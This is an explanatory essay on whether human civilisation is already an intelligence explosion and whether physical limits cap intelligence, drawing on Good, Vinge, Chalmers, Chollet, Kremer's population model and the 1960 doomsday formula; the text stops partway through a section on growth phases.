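# Is human civilisation already an intelligence explosion, and do physical limits cap general intelligence?

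## What do "singularity" and "general intelligence" mean?

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which intelligence produces more intelligence, so that progress speeds up. Most people who forecast one expect it to begin when machines design better machines. Others argue that it began centuries ago, and that human civilisation is improving itself through its schools, laboratories, markets and computers. People also disagree about where such a process would stop. Physics, engineering or the nature of problems might cap intelligence near the human level, far above it, or not at any level that matters. The word "singularity" is used in both disputes and has had several meanings since the 1950s, so two people who disagree about whether humanity is already in a singularity may only be using the word differently.

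### Good's argument

The classic statement of the explosion is a few lines long. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Laid out in steps, his reasoning runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
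2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Its successors can do the same.
5. Therefore machine intelligence will leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before 2000. That prediction was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

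B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since there is an easier and older way of making human brains. Good answered in the paper that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect at some price, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the price. He took for granted that nothing special happens at the human level, and that a project that gets that far will surpass it.

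The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 5, because a machine can be a better designer than its makers and still produce a successor only slightly better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, a 10% gain in one generation could yield 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation would still improve on the last, but the compounded gain would never exceed about 21%, so there would be no explosion.

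Chalmers finds the thesis somewhat plausible and uses Alan Turing as an example. The gap in design ability between Turing and an average person is small on any cosmic scale, yet he argues that it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The example is weaker than it looks because Turing had many colleagues and decades of mathematical logic to build on, so it is unclear how much of the computer to credit to the difference between his brain and an average one.

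### Vinge's essay

While Good wrote about a machine, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described four possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Or people might use biology to improve the human brain directly. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

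He expected rapid change by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds that run those experiments faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals.

The second route matters most for the question of civilisation, because the entity that wakes up has people as parts. Vinge thought the worldwide internet was progressing faster than the other projects he listed for amplifying human intelligence, and might reach the goal first. He also claimed that the computer systems of 1993 would have broken down under their own complexity without the "group mind" of USENET, an early network of discussion groups where administrators traded advice. But he still expected the waking up to happen in the future.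 He considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought technical progress without it would bring only a glut of riches.

He contrasted this with an older use of the word. In the first recorded version of the idea, from 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Vinge observed that von Neumann appeared to mean ordinary progress, not the creation of superhuman minds.

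### Three senses of one word

Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of the term. For present purposes three are enough.

In the strict mathematical sense, a singularity is a date at which some quantity, such as knowledge or computing speed, becomes infinite. Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find this a plausible forecast. In a second sense, a singularity is a point past which prediction fails. Vinge chose the word because old models must be discarded at that point and a new reality takes over. The third and loosest sense covers any radical transformation of human life, even if it was predicted and nothing becomes infinite.

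A history can pass one test for a singularity and fail another. If technology doubles every ten years for two centuries, it grows about a million-fold, and daily life surely becomes unrecognisable. Yet the level of technology is finite on every date, and anyone could have predicted it by extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Sandberg describes a case in which human ability stays constant while machine ability rises by the same small amount each year. Nothing accelerates, but people who pay little attention to differences below the human level will be astonished when machines overtake humans, and their forecasts may be useless afterwards. By contrast, a quantity that grows to infinity along a known formula is predictable, because the formula gives the exact date on which it becomes infinite.

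Prediction can also fail only in part. A spectator who cannot guess a single move by the chess computer Deep Blue can still predict who will win. The strong version of the claim, which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2007 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, therefore goes too far. It holds that a person must play as well as Deep Blue to know where it will move, so the future after superhuman minds is absolutely unpredictable. But Yudkowsky was right that the strong claims about the singularity contradict each other. Someone who extrapolates computer speeds smoothly to 2099, through the arrival of superhuman AI, disagrees both with those who say that nobody can forecast that period and with those who say that progress will jump above the old trend.

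The last few centuries of human history clearly count as a singularity in the sense of transformation but not in the sense of infinity. Whether they count in the sense of failed prediction depends on who made the predictions, when, and about what.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The mathematics behind the strict sense needs one equation. Let x be the quantity that grows, a a positive constant, and b the strength of the feedback:

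dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by x gives a·x^b, the growth rate as a fraction of x's current size. When b is zero, this rate is a, whatever the size of x, so growth is exponential. x then doubles every 0.69/a years forever, but is finite on every date.

When b is above zero the percentage rate itself rises as x rises. This is hyperbolic growth. Starting from x0 at time zero, integration gives

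1/x0^b − 1/x^b = a·b·t

As x grows without limit the second term vanishes, and t approaches 1/(a·b·x0^b). On that date the formula reaches infinity. (If b is below zero, growth continues but its percentage rate falls.)

Doubling times make the contrast easier to see. Suppose one quantity doubles every 10 years. A second also takes 10 years to double the first time, but each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The second quantity would double infinitely many times in 20 years, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20. It corresponds to b = 1 with a starting growth rate of 5% a year.

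| Years elapsed | Doubling time stays at 10 years | Doubling time halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 18.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 19.9 | 4.0 | 200 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value |

The two curves are level after ten years, and the hyperbolic one is lower for most of that decade. It would be hard to predict what happens in year nineteen from the early data.

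The starting growth rate is a·x0^b, and the time to infinity is 1/(b × starting growth rate), so it depends heavily on b. At a starting rate of 5%, infinity is 20 years away if b = 1, 200 years away if b = 0.1 and 2,000 years away if b = 0.01. In the last case, the growth rate rises only from 5% to about 5.3% in the first century, a change that patchy historical records could easily hide from anyone fitting such curves to the human past.

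The best-known story about machines uses the same arithmetic. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky, who later marked the page obsolete. In it, computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time. Once the designers are computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total.

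Nothing physical will follow such a formula to infinity, so some economists refuse to use it. Sandberg discusses one growth model whose designers ruled out both infinite knowledge in finite time and knowledge starting from zero at a definite past date, which left only exponential growth. He objects that a model need not hold for all time to be useful. A hyperbolic curve may describe a period of growth well and then break down near its critical date, in which case the date marks a change in the pattern of growth. This seems right, so the impossibility of reaching infinity is a poor objection to the claim that growth has been hyperbolic so far.

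Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that friction in finite systems typically slows growth long before the critical date, so growth follows an S-shaped curve instead of reaching infinity. The simplest example is the logistic equation, dx/dt = r·(K − x)·x, where K is a ceiling and r sets the pace. While x is small, growth is nearly exponential. As x nears K, (K − x) shrinks towards zero and growth dies away, so the same equation describes both an explosion and a ceiling.

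### Whose intelligence?

General intelligence is the ability to reach goals across a wide range of tasks and environments, including unfamiliar ones. An uncomputable ideal agent called AIXI has the top score on a formal measure built on this idea. The definition does not refer to brains, so it applies to at least three kinds of system: one unaided person, a group, and a person with tools.

The differences between them are large. An organisation can design, build and launch a spacecraft to the moon, which no individual could do alone. A mathematician who uses a computer as rough paper, an image Good borrowed from a colleague's 1946 letter, can check cases that would take a lifetime by hand. Vinge guessed in 1993 that somebody with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get the maximum score on any written intelligence test in existence. If so, many academics and their workstations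 together already had superhuman intelligence compared with an unaided brain.

Superintelligence means general ability far above the human level, and again, whether a system qualifies depends on what it is compared with. Good compared his machine with any single human being. Chalmers also used an individual, but required the system to be at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues compare it with large organisations. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology and culture of 2010. Without a cut-off, human organisations would keep improving with their tools, and could in principle meet any standard by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

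A large company with good computers can therefore be superintelligent compared with one person, but not compared with large companies. Much of the case for calling civilisation an intelligence explosion rests on the first comparison, while the DeepMind paper uses the second.

Thinking faster is also different from thinking better. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weakly" superhuman, and used "strong" superhumanity for a mind different in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to do a thousand years of thinking, would produce even one human insight. The same doubt applies to groups, since a committee has more total hours to think than any one member but may have no deeper insight.

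Some psychologists and philosophers deny that intelligence is one measurable thing. Chalmers shows that the explosion argument requires only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and that correlates with other capacities people care about. Whether it correlates with each of them is a separate factual question, since programming skill could explode while wisdom stays roughly the same.

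### Two independent claims

The claims that the explosion is already under way and that physics caps intelligence are independent, so it is coherent to accept both, either one alone, or neither. The first is about the path that growth has taken, and the second is about where that path must end. Similarly, an epidemic can explode in a village or in a country of fifty million. The size of the population determines when the epidemic has to stop, but has no bearing on whether it has started.

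| | Ceiling close to present human ability | Ceiling far above it, or nowhere that matters |
|---|---|---|
| **Explosion already under way** | Civilisation has climbed the steep part of an S-curve and will soon level off. | A process centuries old continues, and intelligent machines are its latest stage. |
| **Explosion not under way** | Past progress was ordinary accumulation, and machines that match people will have little room to improve. | There is plenty of room, and an explosion begins when machines take over their own design, or never begins. |

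Good, Vinge and Chalmers belong in the bottom right. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics impose limits but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to them.

The words "or never begins" are there because a high limit on intelligence does not guarantee that a singularity will happen. Vinge described a future without one. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude (ten billion times) less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress might then level off because people could not automate the design work needed to continue it. The result would be a golden age and an end to progress, but physical limits would not be the cause.

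A physical limit on intelligence would rule out a "singularity" in the strict sense, in which intelligence becomes infinite, but it would be compatible with the other two senses.

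## Why do some say civilisation is already an intelligence explosion?

Several writers have concluded that human societies have already done what forecasters expect superintelligent machines to do. They give competing accounts of when this happened and whether it has ended. Some think the explosion happened during industrialisation and ended in 1918. Others describe one long process that is still running, or a series of separate explosions with AI as the next.

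### An explosion that ended in 1918

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a very short blog post, the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that the singularity was the industrial revolution and was "over by the close of 1918". He called this a "semi-crank pet notion". As evidence, he listed six things that people expect of a singularity and wrote "Check" after each.

Shalizi begins with technology that grows exponentially but so unpredictably that even geniuses failed to see far ahead. The two are compatible, because total growth can be smooth even when nobody can guess which inventions will drive it. An engineer in 1820 could reasonably have expected much better machines by 1900 without foreseeing the telephone. Shalizi names no failed forecasts, so his claim is plausible but he hasn't demonstrated it.

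The second and third items are a disorienting change in human life, including ecology, habits of thought and social organisation, and the end of age-old constraints of space and time. The change in human life is hard to dispute. The claim about space and time is exaggerated but partly true, since the transatlantic telegraph cut the time news took to cross the ocean from the length of a ship's voyage to minutes. The fourth item, an embrace of the fusion of humans and machines, is the weakest. Factory workers kept pace with looms and some artists celebrated engines, but nobody's thinking merged with a machine in the way Vinge imagined when he wrote about users becoming superhuman through their computers.

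The last two items are vast, inhuman systems of information-processing and control, and their relentless expansion. Shalizi identifies these systems as the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy, public or private. They resemble Vinge's computer network that wakes up with people as its parts, but Shalizi denies that anything woke up. He says markets and bureaucracies calculate ceaselessly but are not intelligent in the way people experience intelligence. He apologises for writing that they have a "drive" to expand, and rejects "purpose" as too human a word.

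His list therefore supports a singularity in the sense of radical transformation, and perhaps also in the sense of failed prediction, but it doesn't describe an intelligence explosion, because none of the six items requires intelligence to produce more intelligence. His end date of 1918 is also hard to defend. It is a natural end for what historians call the long nineteenth century, but markets, bureaucracies and communications all kept expanding afterwards, so the twentieth century would also count as a singularity by these tests.

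### An explosion that is still running

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, published an essay in 2017 against the idea that a machine could set off an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), and the entrepreneur Flo Crivello quotes other parts of it at length in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*.

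Chollet argues that an isolated human can do little. A scientist who makes a discovery depends on colleagues, computers, paper notes, mathematical notation and centuries of earlier results. Chollet suggests that the thinking in the scientist's own head may matter no more to the whole process than one transistor does to a chip. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, and nobody would have taught them to read. He concludes that most human intelligence is in civilisation rather than in the brain. In his view, civilisation has long been improving itself by using its tools to make better ones, including the tools for designing AI, and machines with better brains would be one more improvement of the same kind.

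Chollet and Crivello both accept the feedback loop but disagree about its speed. Chollet thinks progress has been roughly linear, so he denies that the loop is an explosion. Crivello likes the picture of civilisation as an external brain, but he reads the record of economic growth differently from Chollet and concludes that people are already living in the singularity.

Crivello also objects to the transistor comparison. Einstein worked out special relativity as a patent clerk, while many physicists had tenure, good libraries and clever colleagues. If discoveries depended almost entirely on shared knowledge, one of those physicists should have made this one first. Crivello thinks the century of a person's birth accounts for 99% of their ability to control their surroundings, but that good brains are still what is scarce at the frontier of knowledge. The 99% is a guess, but he is right to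 separate the two questions. Shared knowledge explains why an ordinary person today can do things that nobody could do in 1500, but it doesn't explain what limits how fast people add to it.

Tim Tyler makes a broader version of the claim in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. He thinks Good defined the term badly, because an explosion needs only an intelligent system that can modify itself, not an ultraintelligent machine, and people together with their machines are such a system. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers. Even before machines were expert programmers, they translated high-level languages into machine code, tidied up programs and tested them for errors. Tyler traces the explosion back through the internet and tool use to the first brains, and finally treats it as part of a "technology explosion" that is another name for evolution. That category is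 so wide that it includes nearly everything living things have done, and it can't explain why the last three centuries were so different from the thirty before them.

### Tools and the economy

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, the writer Magnus Vinding reaches a similar conclusion by treating intelligence as the product of many tools rather than a separate ingredient. In his view, it is "tools all the way down". RNA is a tool that built another tool, DNA, which helped to build brains. Brains are themselves collections of tools, and they helped to build writing, furnaces and computers. Vinding accepts that differences in IQ have consequences, but he says that a brain is only one part of what lets a person reach goals, and that it is useless for almost all human purposes without the other parts.

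Vinding applies this reasoning to machines that design machines. People have always used the newest tools alongside older ones to make the next generation, and computers already do calculations in that process that no human could do. Even if human software engineers were the main obstacle to better AI, and a million times as many artificial engineers suddenly started work, chip production and energy would soon limit their progress. Making more chips and energy requires mines, factories, transport and construction, so the whole economy would have to advance. For Vinding, asking whether intelligence can explode is therefore basically asking whether the economy can. He accepts that the economy's growth rate has risen rapidly in the past, but thinks that recent trends, especially in hardware, give some reason to doubt that it will do so again.

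He compares intelligence with a country's GDP, which is a single informative number that depends on countless things. People don't generally fear that GDP will explode once it reaches some threshold, and he asks why they should fear this about intelligence.

Reducing the question to economics is useful because anyone who predicts an explosion must then say where the chips and electricity will come from. But the reduction goes too far, because a small part of an economy can grow explosively while the total hardly moves. An industry that makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year would grow 32-fold in five years, yet still equal only about 3% of the original economy. If that industry produced better AI designs on existing hardware, intelligence could explode for several years before Vinding's bottlenecks stopped it, and a great deal might happen in that time. Yudkowsky makes a more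 extreme version of this objection, asking why a machine able to design its own molecular machinery would still need most of the human economy. His version assumes enormous ability from the start, whereas the small-industry example requires only that the industry begins small and doesn't immediately run out of inputs.

### One explosion after another

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a 2026 essay in *Science* by James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, describes a sequence of intelligence explosions rather than a single long process. All three work with Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research team. They say each earlier explosion created a new social unit that could think, and did not upgrade the hardware of individual minds.

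The sequence begins with primates, whose intelligence rose with the size of their social groups and not with the difficulty of their habitats. Human language then let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to reconstruct all of it, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Later, writing, law and bureaucracy stored social intelligence in institutions that plan beyond any member's lifetime. Proponents give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and say the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was. AI comes next, because developers train large language models on the written record of all this social thinking.

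Agüera y Arcas had already described part of this history in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). In a talk that the Harvard Gazette covered in *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he dated the "human intelligence explosion" to when people formed societies. He thinks life computes, and that it becomes more complex when separate organisms merge and cooperate, because two computers that work together form a parallel computer. As evidence, he showed an experiment in which random strings of code in a language with only eight instructions interacted millions of times until self-copying programs appeared. The experiment is relevant to the origin of life, but it is much weaker evidence about empires and scientific institutions, because they don't form from random parts.

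The early and late stages of this history both pose problems for the claim. Brains in the human line grew from about 400 to 1,400 cubic centimetres, so individual hardware improved a great deal in the early stages. Group living may have driven that growth, but then minds and groups improved together, and crediting only the groups is misleading. Writing fits the claim better because, as far as anyone knows, brains have changed little since people began to write. But its effects were slow for an explosion. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who is sympathetic to the general idea, says in *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?* (2025) that writing made little difference for its first several thousand years.

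Evans and colleagues have experimental evidence for the newest stage. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and found that the reasoning often takes the form of a debate between different perspectives that question and check each other. By prompting and amplifying this debate, they found that it partly causes the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. Training that rewarded a model only for correct answers also made its reasoning more conversational.

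They take this as a sign that powerful AI will be a society of billions of humans and far more artificial agents, rather than one gigantic mind. The experiment doesn't favour either conclusion, because the debate takes place inside one model, which one company could own and direct towards one goal. Yudkowsky said in 2017 that it matters little whether a computing system consists of a hundred agents or one, as long as it behaves from the outside as if it had coherent goals. A society of thought running in a single data centre seems to count as both many agents and one.

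It is also unclear what is growing. The *Science* essay describes intelligence as high-dimensional rather than a single quantity, and Agüera y Arcas said the same to Julien Crockett in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). He defined intelligence there as the ability to model the world, oneself and others well enough to predict them and persist through time, and accepted that every living system has some. But an explosion needs something that gets larger. Chalmers's answer to sceptics about IQ applies here too, since the claim needs only some capacity that amplifies itself and matters for other things. But someone has to specify that capacity before anyone can check whether it exploded.

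### Are societies already superintelligent?

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told an audience at Harvard in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. As the Harvard Gazette reported in *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they have capabilities that individuals lack. He also cited Kaizen, a Japanese system used in factories. No company can teach every worker everything about making a car, so workers learn selected facts about the whole production process that help them improve their own step.

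Weyl's claim is about a level of ability, not acceleration. A religion might coordinate millions of people for two thousand years, which no individual could do, without getting any better at it. His theory even allows for decline. He thinks groups depend on common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In his view, censorship and polarising social media destroy common knowledge, so a society can lose collective intelligence while its members stay as clever as before.

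Weyl draws the practical lesson that engineers should treat AI as a way to extend relationships between people. He thinks a digital system cut off from people becomes less useful, and also dangerous because it lacks the feedback that would keep it stable. He told a Columbia audience that "we are the superintelligence". According to the Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social*, his models included a Taiwanese platform that groups users by viewpoint and highlights posts on which opposing groups agree. Such tools might well help a society to think, but whether they do is a separate question from whether the society should be called a "superintelligence".

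DeLong comes closer to claiming an explosion. He describes an "anthology intelligence", a collective intelligence that accumulates and reinforces itself. His 2025 lecture outline says that people don't need to build a superintelligence because they have already built one, and it puts the period of industry, science and global networks under the heading "The Modernity Singularity". In *Anthology Super-Intelligence* (2026) he goes further and says that humans are a cooperative organism whose intelligence emerged from cooperation, rather than clever animals who learned to cooperate.

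To show how weak individuals are, DeLong describes a television programme that leaves two naked people in a wilderness with one tool each. Melissa Miller, an expert in wilderness survival, lost 17 pounds in 21 days in the Ecuadorian Amazon. DeLong estimates that she would have lost only nine by sitting still and fasting. The story illustrates how much people depend on tools and local knowledge, but it can't establish whether intelligence or cooperation came first, because Miller was also far from any environment she had grown up in. DeLong also wonders whether the collective mind is wise or only "more powerfully superstupid".

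### The argument in steps

The different versions share most of one argument:

1. People who work together with tools and records can solve problems that none of them could solve alone. (Empirical.)
2. This collective ability counts as intelligence. (Mostly a matter of definition.)
3. People use the ability to increase it, for example by building schools, instruments and computers. (Empirical.)
4. As a result, the ability has grown at an increasing speed. (Empirical, once someone has said how to measure ability and speed.)
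5. Any process in which intelligence produces more intelligence at an increasing speed is an intelligence explosion. (Definition.)
6. Therefore civilisation is an intelligence explosion.

Everyone discussed so far accepts the first premise. They part ways after that.

| | Does collective ability count as intelligence? | Does it increase itself? | Has progress speeded up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalizi | No | Not discussed | Yes, until 1918 |
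| Chollet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Crivello | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tyler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vinding | Prefers to speak of tools | Yes | At times, but he doubts it will again |
| Evans and colleagues | Yes | Each stage builds on the last | In bursts |
| Weyl | Yes | Not his main subject | Not claimed |
| DeLong | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially since industrialisation |

Shalizi and Chollet therefore do not support the same thesis. Shalizi describes a transformation but does not present it as a growth in intelligence, whereas Chollet describes intelligence that improves itself without exploding.

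The second premise is mostly a matter of definition, but whether a collective has the goals and the wide range that general intelligence requires is a factual question. A company has fairly clear goals, but in *How long before superintelligence?* Tyler denies that companies are superintelligent, because they outperform individuals in some domains and do rather badly in others. Humanity as a whole has the range but hardly has common goals. Two countries at war, for example, have a huge combined ability to solve problems, but they use it to defeat each other's solutions. It makes sense to say that humanity can do more than any person, but calling it one superintelligent agent is a further claim that is often false.

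### Is the claim true only by redefinition?

Chollet's other examples of self-improving systems included robots that manufacture better robots, empires that use their size to conquer more territory, and investors whose money makes more money. Yudkowsky replied that civilisation is self-improving if the word covers any positive feedback loop. That definition also covers a fission bomb, in which neutrons release more neutrons. The claim is then true but nearly uninformative, because it leaves out how fast the loop runs, which is what people want to know.

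He also thinks the wide definition encourages a bad inference, which he calls "precedented, therefore harmless". Supernovas and hydrogen bombs both release energy through fusion, but governments' experience of controlling hydrogen bombs doesn't mean they could control a supernova. Likewise, putting civilisation and a self-improving machine in one category is no evidence that the machine would be slow or manageable.

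In a 2021 *New Yorker* article on self-improving computers, quoted by the blogger skybrian, the writer Ted Chiang says that the rate of innovation is rising but that "technological explosion" describes this better than "intelligence explosion". Tools for thinking are only some of the tools involved, and the growth comes from billions of people using them. His objection has some force if the word "intelligence" can be deleted from a claim about an intelligence explosion without losing any of the claim's content.

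The argument's force depends on what "speeding up" means in the fourth premise. If exponential growth is enough, a savings account that pays 3% a year counts as an explosion, and so does almost everything else that grows. If the percentage growth rate itself has to rise, as it does in hyperbolic growth, the savings account no longer counts, and civilisation counts only if its growth rate has risen over time. This stricter reading makes the thesis a non-trivial claim about history, one that depends on the record of population, output and invention and could easily have turned out false.

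### What the claim changes about the future

The best reply to the charge of redefinition is that the claim changes what one should expect next. Good considered the first machine that can design better machines than people can to be very important. If the explosion began long ago, that machine arrives partway through it. Tyler expects people to leave software development gradually, as they review the machines' code less and less often, and thinks progress will already be rapid when the last reviewer leaves. Vinding expects AI's need for hardware and energy to keep it tied to the rest of the economy.

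Evans and colleagues argue that if the next explosion takes the form of a society, efforts to prevent a single all-powerful mind may be wasted. They want institutions that give artificial agents fixed roles, just as a courtroom has a judge and a jury no matter who serves. For example, an AI in a labour department could check a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and other AI systems could check the government's. Someone who expected Good's machine would have different priorities, so the disagreement matters for policy.

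But these forecasts also assume that AI will affect civilisation as earlier tools did, which doesn't follow from calling civilisation an explosion. Chollet makes this assumption openly when he writes that better brains will change the loop no more than any previous intelligence-enhancing technology. But writing, printing, laboratories and computers improved almost everything in the loop except people's brains, so the past may be a poor guide to what happens when brains improve too. Chollet answers that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, which Yudkowsky calls "a startling assertion". The forecast depends far more on who is right about that than on whether the industrial revolution counts as a singularity.

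Even if Chollet is right about brains, it doesn't follow that future progress will be smooth. Someone in 1700 who expected the next two centuries to bring the same slow improvement as the past would have been badly wrong. If civilisation is an explosion that comes in stages, its history includes sudden increases in speed, which makes another more plausible.

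## Does the record of human growth look like an explosion?

Nobody has measured the intelligence of past societies, so researchers who want to know whether civilisation's growth rate has risen use population and economic output instead. Population is a rough measure of what people knew how to do before about 1800, because most people then lived barely above subsistence, and a society that learned to get more food from its land ended up with more people rather than richer ones.

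By this measure growth has clearly sped up. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer assembled population estimates reaching back a million years. They show annual growth of less than 0.00073% between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, 0.073% until 1600, and about 2% in the 1960s. It is much harder to say whether the rise was smooth or came in jumps, and why it stopped.

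### A formula that reaches infinity in November 2026

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois published the best-known formula for this acceleration. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with a contrast between people and other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each extra fly slows the growth of the rest. People can talk to each other and form coalitions. In the extreme case humanity acts as a single player in a game against nature, and every extra person makes that player stronger. The engineers therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N, which leads to

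N = K / τ^k

where τ is the number of years left until N becomes infinite. They chose K, k and the final date to match 24 published estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The best fit had K at 179 billion, k at 0.99 and the date at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The decimal falls in mid-November, and 13 November 2026 is a Friday.

In the earlier notation for hyperbolic growth, b is 1/k, or about 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, and each doubling takes about half the time that remains. The formula typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7%. The engineers calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They were presumably joking about infinity, but they used the fit to argue for population control. Since technology had always managed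 to feed the growing population, they wrote, their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

In early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the world has about 8.3 billion people, while the formula gives 1.7 trillion. The table compares the actual population with the formula's figure at earlier dates, using Kremer's counts up to 1990 and modern estimates after that.

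| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For about three decades after publication, the real population was higher than the formula predicted. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, made the same observation about 1994, halfway to the date. But the growth rate had peaked in the late 1960s, and by the mid-1970s it was below the rate the formula required. The total took another twenty years to fall below the prediction. A quantity can therefore stay close to a hyperbolic curve for decades after the process that produced the curve has changed, so someone who watches only the total will notice the change late.

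The formula also fits the distant past badly. Extended backwards, it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Even within its own period, it gives 95 million people in the year 1, while Kremer's table has 170 million. The 7% figure therefore depends heavily on which ancient estimates the engineers happened to find.

### More people, more ideas, more people

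Von Foerster and his colleagues had a curve and a loose story about coalitions. Kremer derived a similar curve from two ordinary economic assumptions, and his argument has four steps:

1. Output depends on technology (A), on the number of people (p) and on land, which is fixed. He writes it as Y = A·p^α, with α below one, because twice as many farmers on the same land don't harvest twice as much.
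2. When income per person rises above a certain level, population grows until crowding pushes income back down. This is Malthus's assumption. It makes population proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.
3. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention without using it up. So technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is the inventiveness of an average person.
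4. Together these give population a growth rate of g·p/(1−α), which is proportional to population.

The third step makes the growth hyperbolic. A plough design takes the same effort to think up whether a hundred people use it or a hundred million, so a larger population gets more inventions and each invention helps more people. If the pace of invention did not depend on population, growth would only be exponential.

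Kremer tested this by comparing population with its subsequent growth rate over 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. With each extra billion people, annual growth was an estimated 0.52 percentage points faster (standard error 0.03). If inventions arrived regardless of population, the figure would be zero. Three other sets of population estimates gave figures between 0.50 and 0.82. This is good evidence that growth rose with population, but weaker evidence that population caused the rise, since trade, writing and cities also increased over the same period.

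His second test deals with that problem more directly. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

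| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Kremer calculates a 1 in 24 chance that the four inhabited regions would fall into this order at random. That is suggestive, but bigger continents also have more plant and animal species worth domesticating, which could produce the same order even if the number of inventors made no difference. The model predicts the regions' population densities less well than their order. It puts the density of the Americas at less than a sixth of the estimate, and it reaches the Old World's density only if population affects growth about six times as strongly as in his historical regression. Kremer acknowledges both problems and suggests that differences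 in land quality, a low estimate of the starting population or the simplicity of his equations could explain them.

### One curve or several phases?

The same history also fits a switch to a new mode of growth. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky treats it as undisputed that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before, but he leaves open whether it accelerated continuously or switched modes.

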